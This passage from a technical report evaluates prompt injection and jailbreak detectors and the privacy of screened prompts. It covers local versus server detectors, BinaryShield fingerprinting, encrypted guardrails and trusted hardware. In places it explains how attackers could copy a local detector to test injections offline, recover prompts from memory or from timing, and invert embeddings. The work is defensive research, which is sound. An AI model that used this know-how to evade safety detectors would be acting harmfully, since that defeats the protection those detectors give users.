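The debate reduced false positives with Gemma and Llama but also made them miss many more attacks. It helped only Phi, which still missed about three-quarters of the attacks. Wu and Maslowski had adjusted the instructions for Gemma and reused them for the other two models, which may partly explain the low recall. The choice of model made a larger difference than the debate.

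On a third dataset, a mixture of harmless prompts and jailbreaks from the company Qualifire, CourtGuard classified between 55 and 71 percent of prompts correctly, and the single judges between 64 and 76 percent. Qualifire's own detector, Sentinel, has 395 million parameters, scored 97.6 percent and took about 0.02 seconds per text. Wu and Maslowski don't specify whether that score measures the same thing as theirs, and it comes from Qualifire, which also published the dataset. They also give two different figures for CourtGuard's recall with Gemma on this dataset, 65 percent in one place and 83 percent in another.

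A local language model can take several seconds to classify a prompt, and it needs a lot of memory. Gemma 3 12B takes up 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and still takes up 6 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. That is feasible on a good laptop or a company server, but not on most phones.

A small detector can be more accurate than a larger hosted model. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* reported detection rates on web pages of 35 percent for small models such as Prompt Guard 2, 85 percent for GPT-5, and 91 percent for BrowseSafe, which Perplexity built for this task. In the later test by Chen and colleagues, a specialised detector with 0.8 billion parameters outperformed GPT-6 Astra. An operator may therefore not have to give up accuracy to keep prompts local if the detector was trained on the kind of text it will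 check.

### What Chrome and Microsoft Defender send back

Since May 2025, Google's Chrome browser has used Gemini Nano, a language model stored on the user's computer, to detect fake technical support pages. It doesn't look for prompt injection, but it is an example of a widely used local detector that reports to a server. According to *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025), Chrome gives a page's contents to the model when the page does something typical of these scams, such as locking the keyboard. The model extracts information such as the page's apparent intent. Chrome sends this to Google's Safe Browsing service, which combines it with other information about the site and makes the final decision.

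Chrome sends the model's output only for users who have turned on Enhanced Protection. Other users benefit indirectly when Google adds the dangerous sites it discovers to its blocklists. Local analysis also has a security advantage here, because the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes and some sites show Google's crawlers a different page from the one users see.

Petrovic (2025) found the model's instructions a few months before the launch. They tell the model to identify the brand the page represents and summarise the page's intent in one sentence, and add "Do not leak PII data" (personally identifiable information). This sends much less than the full page, but the privacy protection depends on a small model following an instruction. A one-sentence summary can also be revealing. For an email, it might be "a clinic asks the patient to book a second scan".

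Chrome also has a prompt injection classifier that checks every page its AI agent reads and can stop the agent from acting on it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) doesn't specify whether the classifier runs on the device.

A version of Microsoft's Defender security software for companies inspects an AI agent's prompts, tool calls and tool results, and blocks unsafe actions on the employee's computer, though the scoring may happen elsewhere. When Defender detects an injection, it sends the employer's security team an alert that, according to Microsoft, includes the affected agent and details of the running programs. The team also gets a central inventory of the agents on employees' computers, linked to devices and users. An employee therefore can't assume that a detector on a work laptop keeps their activity from their employer.

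### Updates, copies and campaigns

A vendor can update a hosted detector for every customer at once, but a local one stays out of date until the user updates their software. SecurityWeek reports that researchers told Apple in October 2025 about a way around the protections on its on-device model, and that Apple fixed it the following year in iOS 26.4. Users who postponed that update stayed exposed for longer.

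Updates can also reach devices unevenly. Android is gaining a way to send phones new rules for detecting malicious apps, but it requires Android 17, according to Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave*. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a stronger on-device model for detecting scam messages, available only on the latest flagship phones in three countries. Injection detectors would probably also be weakest on old or cheap phones.

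Automatic updates solve part of this problem, and Parker credits them with getting Chrome's fixes to users quickly. The developer should sign each update with a secret key so that the device can verify its source and reject altered copies. A signed update still doesn't help a phone that is too old to run the new detector.

An attacker can also copy a local detector and test thousands of injections against it without alerting anyone. Keeping a local detector secret is difficult, as Petrovic's discovery of Chrome's instructions shows. Frequent updates make each copy useful for less time, and a second detector on a server adds a check that the attacker cannot study offline. An attacker can often open an account with a hosted service and practise there too, but those attempts would appear in the provider's logs.

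The ability to compare inputs across many users is the hardest thing to replace when the detector runs on the device. Suppose an attacker sends the same injection to 10,000 people, and every local detector scores it just below the threshold. Each device has only one slightly unusual email, but a central service would have 10,000 nearly identical ones, which is suspicious in itself.

Users could opt in to reporting such emails. If 2 percent did, the developer would get about 200 reports of this campaign, easily enough to notice it. Opt-in reports work badly for targeted attacks. If an attacker emailed only five people, there would be a 90 percent chance that none had opted in. The people who wrote the reported emails also would not have agreed to share them. A device could report a fingerprint of the email instead of its text, which would expose less.

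### Sending doubtful cases to a server

A local detector can also screen text first, clearing texts with low scores, blocking those with very high scores, and sending the rest to a larger detector on a server. Most harmless text then stays on the device, and the larger detector handles only the difficult cases.

Most of the texts that leave the device are still harmless. Suppose an inbox receives 10,000 emails, ten of which are attacks, and the device sends the server everything that nokast-secureRAG flags. At the rates Rai measured, the server would receive about 270 emails. This is far better for privacy than sending all 10,000, but about 260 of the private emails sent would be false positives.

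Those 260 would not be a random sample, since detectors tend to flag text that contains instructions or discusses security. Google (2026) used a similar two-stage method to search the public web, with phrase matching first and Gemini second, but this exposed no secrets because the pages were already public.

The server also can't catch an attack that the local detector clears. If the local detector sends on 90 percent of attacks and the server catches 95 percent of those, the overall recall is 85.5 percent. A developer can raise recall by sending more texts to the server, but this reduces privacy. It would help if the local detector could identify doubtful cases, but this seems difficult. Rai's detector has a "suspicious" label for them, but it correctly labelled only one of the six suspicious texts in the test.

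In *The Cognitive Firewall*, Lan and Kaul (2026) tested a different division of work for browser agents. Their first stage runs in the browser and looks for hidden text, such as text that is nearly transparent or off the screen. Everything that passes goes to a cloud model, which looks for manipulation and plans the agent's actions. A final stage in the browser blocks requests to unapproved websites and requests that would change something when the user only asked for information.

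The first stage stopped 13.1 percent of 1,000 attacks, and the full system reduced the attack success rate to 0.88 percent. The first stage uses only simple rules about a page's appearance, so its low recall is weak evidence of what a trained local detector could do. The design also sends the cloud model all the harmless pages, not just the doubtful ones. This doesn't expose the pages to another party if the agent already uses that cloud model for planning, but the design would do little to keep an inbox private.

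An application can sometimes send less than the full text. Chrome's agent has a second model that approves or rejects each proposed action using only metadata about the action, not the web page itself. Parker explains that this design is meant to stop a malicious page from manipulating the second model directly, but the same approach would also keep the text of an email off a server.

The application can also ask the user, rather than a server, whether to allow an action. Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, demonstrates code that runs before every tool call and asks for confirmation before an assistant spends money. The user knows whether they wanted the action, which a detector has to infer, and no one else receives the text. But if the application asks too often, users may start approving everything.

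### Prompts left behind by local software

Keeping a prompt on the device does not guarantee that it stays private. In September 2026, *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) tested llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama, three popular programs for running language models locally. The results matter for local detectors because llama.cpp and Ollama can run nokast-secureRAG. The researchers put a unique random code in each prompt and later searched the computer for that code.

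After llama.cpp finished answering, the researchers found 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt in the computer's memory. The program makes copies as it processes a request and releases the memory without erasing it. When 12 users sent prompts one after another, the researchers could still recover prompts from 11 of them at the end. A modified version that erased some of the copies reduced the recoverable text by 69 percent, but traces of 11 users remained. The researchers assumed that the attacker could already run a program under the user's account, such as a malicious add-on.

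LM Studio also wrote prompts to an unencrypted log file by default, where the researchers could still find them days later. Turning off one setting stopped the logging. The researchers found no such copies on disk from Ollama, and neither program sent prompts over the internet during the tests.

Other flaws matter more for a company server with many users. In llama.cpp, anyone with a valid key can load another user's conversation if the operator turns on a feature for saving conversations. This worked in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model repeated the other user's secret. Ibrahim and colleagues reported the flaws they found to the developers.

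An attacker can also learn about other people's prompts from response times. llama.cpp reuses its calculations when two prompts begin with the same text. One model took 20 milliseconds to start answering when the server had already processed the opening text, and 786 milliseconds when it had not. The difference was still clear over an ordinary internet connection. An attacker can therefore guess how someone's prompt begins, send the guess, and tell from the delay whether it was right.

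In July 2026, the researchers counted 32,723 Ollama servers and 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone on the internet could reach. They did not try to retrieve prompts from the servers.

If an assistant uses a cloud model, adding a local language model as a detector can create extra copies of private text on the user's computer. A small classifier that runs inside the application avoids the shared server but may also leave copies in memory. Operators can turn off prompt logs, block outside connections, and give each user a separate process. Closing the process after use also helps, since the researchers found no prompts in the memory they examined after llama.cpp had shut down.

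## Sharing fingerprints and screening encrypted prompts

When detectors run on users' own devices, nobody can easily notice one attack that reaches many people or several services. Three methods keep some of the benefits of a central system without giving anyone a readable store of prompts. Services can share fingerprints of prompts instead of the prompts. A server can run a detector on prompts that stay encrypted throughout. Or a server can decrypt prompts only inside protected hardware, after the user's device has checked what software is running there.

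### How BinaryShield makes a fingerprint

BinaryShield, the system from Gill and colleagues, turns a flagged prompt into a fingerprint in four steps:

1. Redaction software replaces personal details with placeholders.
2. An embedding model turns the redacted text into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the main tests.
3. BinaryShield keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 for a positive number and 0 for any other.
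4. It flips each bit at random with probability 1/(*e*^α + 1), where α is the privacy budget for one bit. With a budget of 2, about 12 percent of the bits flip.

Suppose an attack has the embedding (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6, 0.2, −0.1, 0.5, −0.4). Its signs give the code 10101010. A paraphrase might have a small negative third number, which would give 10001010, a difference of one bit. If the random step then flips the last bit of the first code, the two codes differ by two bits.

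The service sends the fingerprint to the company's other services, which fingerprint the prompts in their own logs the same way and count the bits that differ (the Hamming distance). A distance below a threshold is a match. Each service reports only how many matches it found and decides for itself how to respond.

The random flips make matching harder. At a budget of 2, two fingerprints of the same prompt differ in about 161 of 768 bits on average, because each has its own flips, compared with about 384 for two unrelated random codes. When GPT-4o replaced ten words in each attack, the best threshold was 276 bits. A service could add no noise to fingerprints that stay in its own logs. This would reduce the average difference between a logged fingerprint and a shared one of the same prompt from 161 bits to about 92, without exposing anything more.

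### How well the fingerprints match

Gill and colleagues compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older method for finding near-duplicate web pages. SimHash relies on wording, so it does well when an attacker changes a few words. With 20 words replaced, its F1 score was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for BinaryShield. When GPT-4o paraphrased the whole attack, SimHash's score fell to 0.77 and BinaryShield's to 0.94.

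The paraphrase test is easier than searching a real log. Half of its pairs were an attack and its paraphrase, and the other half were two unrelated harmless prompts, so it didn't measure how often an attack matches a harmless prompt or a different attack. BinaryShield's precision of 0.92 and recall of 0.95 imply that it wrongly matched about 8 percent of the harmless pairs. If an attack matched harmless prompts at that rate, one fingerprint would produce about 8,000 false matches in a log of 100,000 prompts. A stricter threshold would remove many of these but miss more paraphrases.

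In a second test, closer to real use, Gill and colleagues hid paraphrased attacks among chatbot conversations from *WildChat* and searched for each one using the original attack. With 100,000 entries in the log, the closest match was the right one 79.2 percent of the time with fingerprints and 85.3 percent with unprotected embeddings. The right entry was among the five closest 92.9 percent of the time with fingerprints and 96.5 percent with embeddings, so an investigator willing to check five candidates loses little by using fingerprints.

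In this test, however, the log always contained the attack. If a service had never received the attack, its log would still have a closest entry, and the service would need a reliable threshold to recognise that the entry was unrelated. The test also used a different embedding model, from OpenAI, and longer fingerprints, which the reported storage figures put at 3,072 bits each. Random bit flips average out better over a longer fingerprint, so a 768-bit one might not work as well.

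Searching is fast. Looking up 968 attacks among 100,000 fingerprints took 0.38 seconds, compared with 14.52 seconds for ordinary embeddings.

The attacks were all in English and came from collections of jailbreaks. An indirect injection may be harder to match because it can be one sentence in a long email. The embedding represents the whole email, so the same injected sentence could produce very different fingerprints in an invoice and in a party invitation. Fingerprinting each passage separately might help, but it would create more fingerprints to share and more chances for a false match.

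### What a fingerprint gives away

Gill and colleagues don't share the embeddings because an attacker can often reconstruct the text from them. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, recovered 47.4 percent of short health-related instructions exactly, apart from capitals and spacing, from the embeddings of one OpenAI model. BinaryShield discards most of the information in an embedding and adds noise to the rest. Gill and colleagues say this makes reconstruction practically impossible, but acknowledge that they did not test it.

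Their formal argument rests on differential privacy, but the budget of 2 covers only one bit. It means that a 1 in the fingerprint is at most *e*², or 7.4, times as likely if the true bit is 1 as if it is 0. A change of prompt can change many bits at once, and the budgets for those bits add up. If two prompts have codes that differ in *k* places, the total budget is

ε = *k* × α.

For two prompts whose 768-bit codes differ in half their bits, this is 384 × 2 = 768. The guarantee then allows one prompt to be *e*⁷⁶⁸ times as likely as the other to produce a given fingerprint. That number has more than 330 digits, so the guarantee has no practical meaning.

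Lowering the budget ruins the matching long before the guarantee becomes useful. The table uses the 3,072-bit codes from the log test. The first four rows come from a log of 50,000 entries, on which unprotected embeddings were 86.0 percent accurate. The last row comes from the log of 100,000 entries.

| Budget per bit | Bits flipped | Closest entry correct | Total budget if half the bits differ |
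|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 0% | 154 |
| 0.75 | 32% | 14.2% | 1,152 |
| 1 | 27% | 44.1% | 1,536 |
| 1.5 | 18% | 72.6% | 2,304 |
| 2 | 12% | 79.2% | 3,072 |

Search quality remains very low even if the privacy guarantee is allowed a tiny chance of failure. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated that a total privacy budget of 16 for a 256-bit code would require flipping 46.1 percent of the bits. In their document searches with two embedding models, this random flipping left 5.7 percent of the normal search quality.

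A guarantee based on distance suits fingerprints better. *BRR* (2021) randomly flipped bits in binary codes for single words, giving protection that weakens as the distance between two codes grows. Similar texts become hard to tell apart, but very different ones remain distinguishable. A fingerprint with such a guarantee might conceal which of two clinics a patient mentioned, but not that the prompt was about a clinic. Even this protection is weak at a privacy budget of 2 per bit. If changing the clinic's name altered four bits, the total budget would be 8, and an observer who began with even odds could become 99.97 percent sure of the right name.

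Anyone who can match fingerprints can also test guesses. Suppose a detector wrongly flags an employee's question about leaving for a competitor. Someone at another service who suspects the employee asked this can write a similar question, fingerprint it and measure its distance from the shared fingerprint. The better BinaryShield recognises paraphrased attacks, the less exact this guess has to be. Noise strong enough to prevent guessing would also prevent the matching that fingerprints are for. The BinaryShield paper's threat model covers only outside attackers with no access to fingerprints, not a curious colleague at a service that receives them.

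A very loose guarantee doesn't prove that someone can recover the text, so reconstruction has to be tested directly. Hua and colleagues tested it on their own 256-bit codes. Their attack uses a language model to propose texts and keep refining those whose codes come closest to the target. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original's. They also trained classifiers to infer the topic of news articles and who wrote newsgroup posts. Those results are F1 scores, averaged over the topics or authors.

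| What the attacker has | Successful reconstructions | Topic | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 92% | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 256-bit code | 59% | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| 256-bit code with noise | 25% | 0.85 | 0.17 |

Keeping only the signs of an embedding's values and adding noise therefore makes the text much harder to reconstruct, but its topic is still almost as easy to infer. One original text was about a high school bowling foundation. The text reconstructed from the full embedding was about a nonprofit "US Bowling Foundation", while the text reconstructed from the binary code without noise was about a bank.

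These results apply only loosely to BinaryShield. By a rough calculation from Hua and colleagues' formula, their noise flips at least a tenth of the bits, which is comparable to BinaryShield's noise. However, they trained their codes for document search and used a different method to choose which bits to flip. BinaryShield's codes are also three to twelve times as long, which gives an attacker more information. But BinaryShield redacts some of the most damaging details before it encodes a prompt.

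An attack designed for BinaryShield might also do better than a general-purpose one. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that learns to remove protective noise from embeddings without access to a clean copy. It targets Gaussian noise, which shifts each number slightly, rather than flipped bits. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) found that rounding embeddings to 8-bit numbers made an existing reconstruction method much less effective, but warned that an attacker who knew about the rounding might regain some of that effectiveness.

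Sending the same prompt's fingerprint several times with fresh noise would weaken the protection further. With five copies, a majority vote on each bit would leave only about 1.4 percent of the bits wrong, down from 12 percent. Hua and colleagues' system avoids this by storing the first noisy code and reusing it. Combining copies also helps against mass attacks. If 200 people report noisy fingerprints of one injection, a security team can recover its code almost perfectly, while the fingerprint of an email that only one person received keeps all its noise.

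### Running a detector on encrypted prompts

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. For example, a user's device encrypts 3 and 4, the server multiplies the encrypted values, and the device decrypts the result as 12. Addition works the same way, so a server can in principle run a whole language model on an encrypted prompt and return an encrypted answer.

This takes a lot of computation because a language model needs operations other than addition and multiplication. The server has to approximate these with polynomials, which it can calculate by adding and multiplying. Each multiplication also uses up part of an encrypted number's limited capacity. When the capacity runs out, the server has to refresh the number with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

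A server that runs a model this way can't inspect the prompts for attacks. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, solve this by running the detector on the encrypted prompt too. The detector produces an encrypted number *g*, which is close to 1 for a safe prompt and close to 0 for an attack. If *Y* represents the model's next token and *R* the next token of a fixed refusal, the server returns

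*Z* = *gY* + (1 − *g*)*R* + noise.

The device decrypts the model's answer when *g* is 1 and the refusal when *g* is 0. The server does the same calculation in both cases and doesn't learn whether it sent the answer or the refusal.

The server adds random noise, in proportion to 1 − *g*, because *g* is never exactly 0 or 1. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens, the model's answer is the first, and the refusal is the fourth. Without noise, at *g* = 0.01, the device would receive (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99), and a malicious user could recover the blocked answer from the small first number. With noise, the device in Min and colleagues' example receives about (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94). The fourth number is still clearly the largest, but the first no longer reveals the answer.

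Min and colleagues tested three detectors with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the main model. Llama Guard is a separate language model that classifies the prompt. JBShield compares the main model's activations with patterns typical of harmful requests and of jailbreaks. GradSafe calculates how training the main model to comply with the request would change its weights, and checks whether those changes resemble the ones for known unsafe prompts.

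| Detector | Attacks let through | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 11.0% | 0% | None |
| Llama Guard | 38.7% | 7.1% | 1.83% | About 140 GiB |
| JBShield | 77.0% | 11.0% | 0.06% | About 5 GiB |
| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 0.17% | About 110 GiB |

The encrypted detectors made the same decision as their ordinary versions in 99.7 percent of cases, so almost all of their weaknesses come from the detectors rather than the encryption. JBShield blocked nearly a quarter of the attacks but did not reduce the success rate, because the main model would have resisted the blocked attacks anyway. At least 98.5 percent of attacks spread over several messages got through, whichever detector was used. The 0.3 percent of decisions that differed under encryption could also matter where attacks are rare. If even a third of them were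 new false alarms, they could use up an entire 0.1 percent false-positive allowance.

The detectors added no delay because they ran on a second H200, a large data-centre GPU, and always finished before the main model had generated its 200-token answer. Min and colleagues don't report how long an answer took, so the result doesn't show that the system is fast enough for an email assistant. Llama Guard can also share encrypted data with the main model and use no extra memory, but the server can then handle only eight requests at once instead of sixteen.

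All the attacks were jailbreaks written or submitted by the user. For indirect injection, the device would have to encrypt the retrieved emails as well, and this set-up limits the whole input to 2,048 tokens. But the user would be the victim, and so would have no reason to recover a blocked answer. The user's device also decrypts any tool call before carrying it out, so it could run a further check on the action without sending anything to the server.

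A small detector such as logistic regression would take much less computation to run under encryption, because it needs little beyond multiplication and addition. The device could compute and encrypt the embedding, and the server could return an encrypted score. This would let a security company keep its detector's weights secret while the user kept the email private. If the company is willing to publish the weights, it's simpler to run the detector on the device.

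Because the server can't read the prompts or the verdicts, the operator gets no record of attacks. The server couldn't log early failed attempts, as David C advises. An attacker could keep trying new wordings, and the operator would know only how many requests the account had sent.

### Searching another service's records

Homomorphic encryption could also make attack records searchable while exposing less than a full-length fingerprint would. Hua and colleagues designed such a search for private document collections. The searcher sends a noisy 256-bit code, which the collection's owner uses to pick a shortlist. The searcher then sends an encrypted embedding. The owner computes its similarity to each shortlisted document without decrypting the embedding, and only the searcher can read the scores.

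With the same noise as in the reconstruction test, a shortlist of 2,000 kept 99.4 percent of normal search quality. The encrypted part of the search took about 0.4 seconds on a server running 128 parallel threads. Microsoft might use a search like this to check whether an attack on its business service resembles one its consumer service has received.

Hua and colleagues did not test the method on attack logs, and it would need changes. It hides from the owner which item matched, but the consumer service would need to find the match to investigate it. The short noisy code also remains readable, and the researchers reconstructed a quarter of the texts from the same kind of code.

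### Trusted hardware

Trusted hardware lets a server work on readable text while keeping that text from the people who run the server. The processor decrypts a prompt only inside a protected area, and it can prove to the user's device which software is running there. This proof, called attestation, works as follows:

1. When the server starts, the hardware computes a code that identifies the exact software it has loaded.
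2. The hardware signs this code with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the code on a list of approved software.
4. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can decrypt it.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple lists the approved server software in a public log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. It designed the servers to delete each request after answering it and to prevent Apple staff from reading requests. Google announced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in 2025 to run its Gemini models for phone features.

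Attestation verifies which program is running, but not that the program is safe. A program that logged every prompt could pass the check if it were on the approved list, so someone has to inspect the published software to confirm that it does what the company says. The user must also trust the hardware's maker. Apple and Google each design the main chips and operate the servers, so independent inspection matters more than it would if separate companies did the two jobs.

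Hua and colleagues note that the hardware can also leak information, either through the pattern in which a program reads memory, even when the contents are encrypted, or through flaws in the processor. They cite Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted keys from SGX, Intel's protected area. An attacker with such a key could forge the proof that a server is running approved software. Homomorphic encryption avoids this weakness because the server never holds the key that decrypts the prompt.

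Trusted hardware lets the detector work on ordinary text, without polynomial approximations. The detector can use the user's request, every retrieved email and the proposed action together, so trusted hardware suits detectors that need the most context. Neither Apple nor Google appears to have published a test of a prompt injection detector's accuracy or delay in these systems. Accuracy should be the same as on an ordinary server, since the calculation is the same.

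### Which uses of prompts each method supports

The three methods support different uses of prompt data.

| Method | Scoring an input | Training a detector | Tracing attacks across services |
|---|---|---|---|
| BinaryShield | Only by comparing it with known attacks | Indirectly, when a service finds matching prompts in its own logs | Yes |
| HE-Guardrail | Yes, at a high computing cost | No | No |
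| Trusted hardware | Yes, but without published tests on injection | Possible in principle | Possible if the protected area keeps records |

BinaryShield can't replace a detector, because a service has to recognise an attack before it can share the fingerprint. It also doesn't give other services examples of harmless text. HE-Guardrail needs an already trained detector, and its developer can't learn from mistakes unless users choose to report them.

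Trusted hardware is the only one of the three that could support training on raw prompts from several operators. Each operator would check the training software and then send encrypted prompts, and the protected area would release only the finished detector. The training software could combine all the examples, which would avoid the trouble federated learning has when only a few clients have examples of attacks. But the detector could still reveal something about the prompts, so it might need differential privacy. Training would also require the protected area to hold many people's prompts for hours or days, whereas Apple designed its servers to delete each request as soon as they have answered it.
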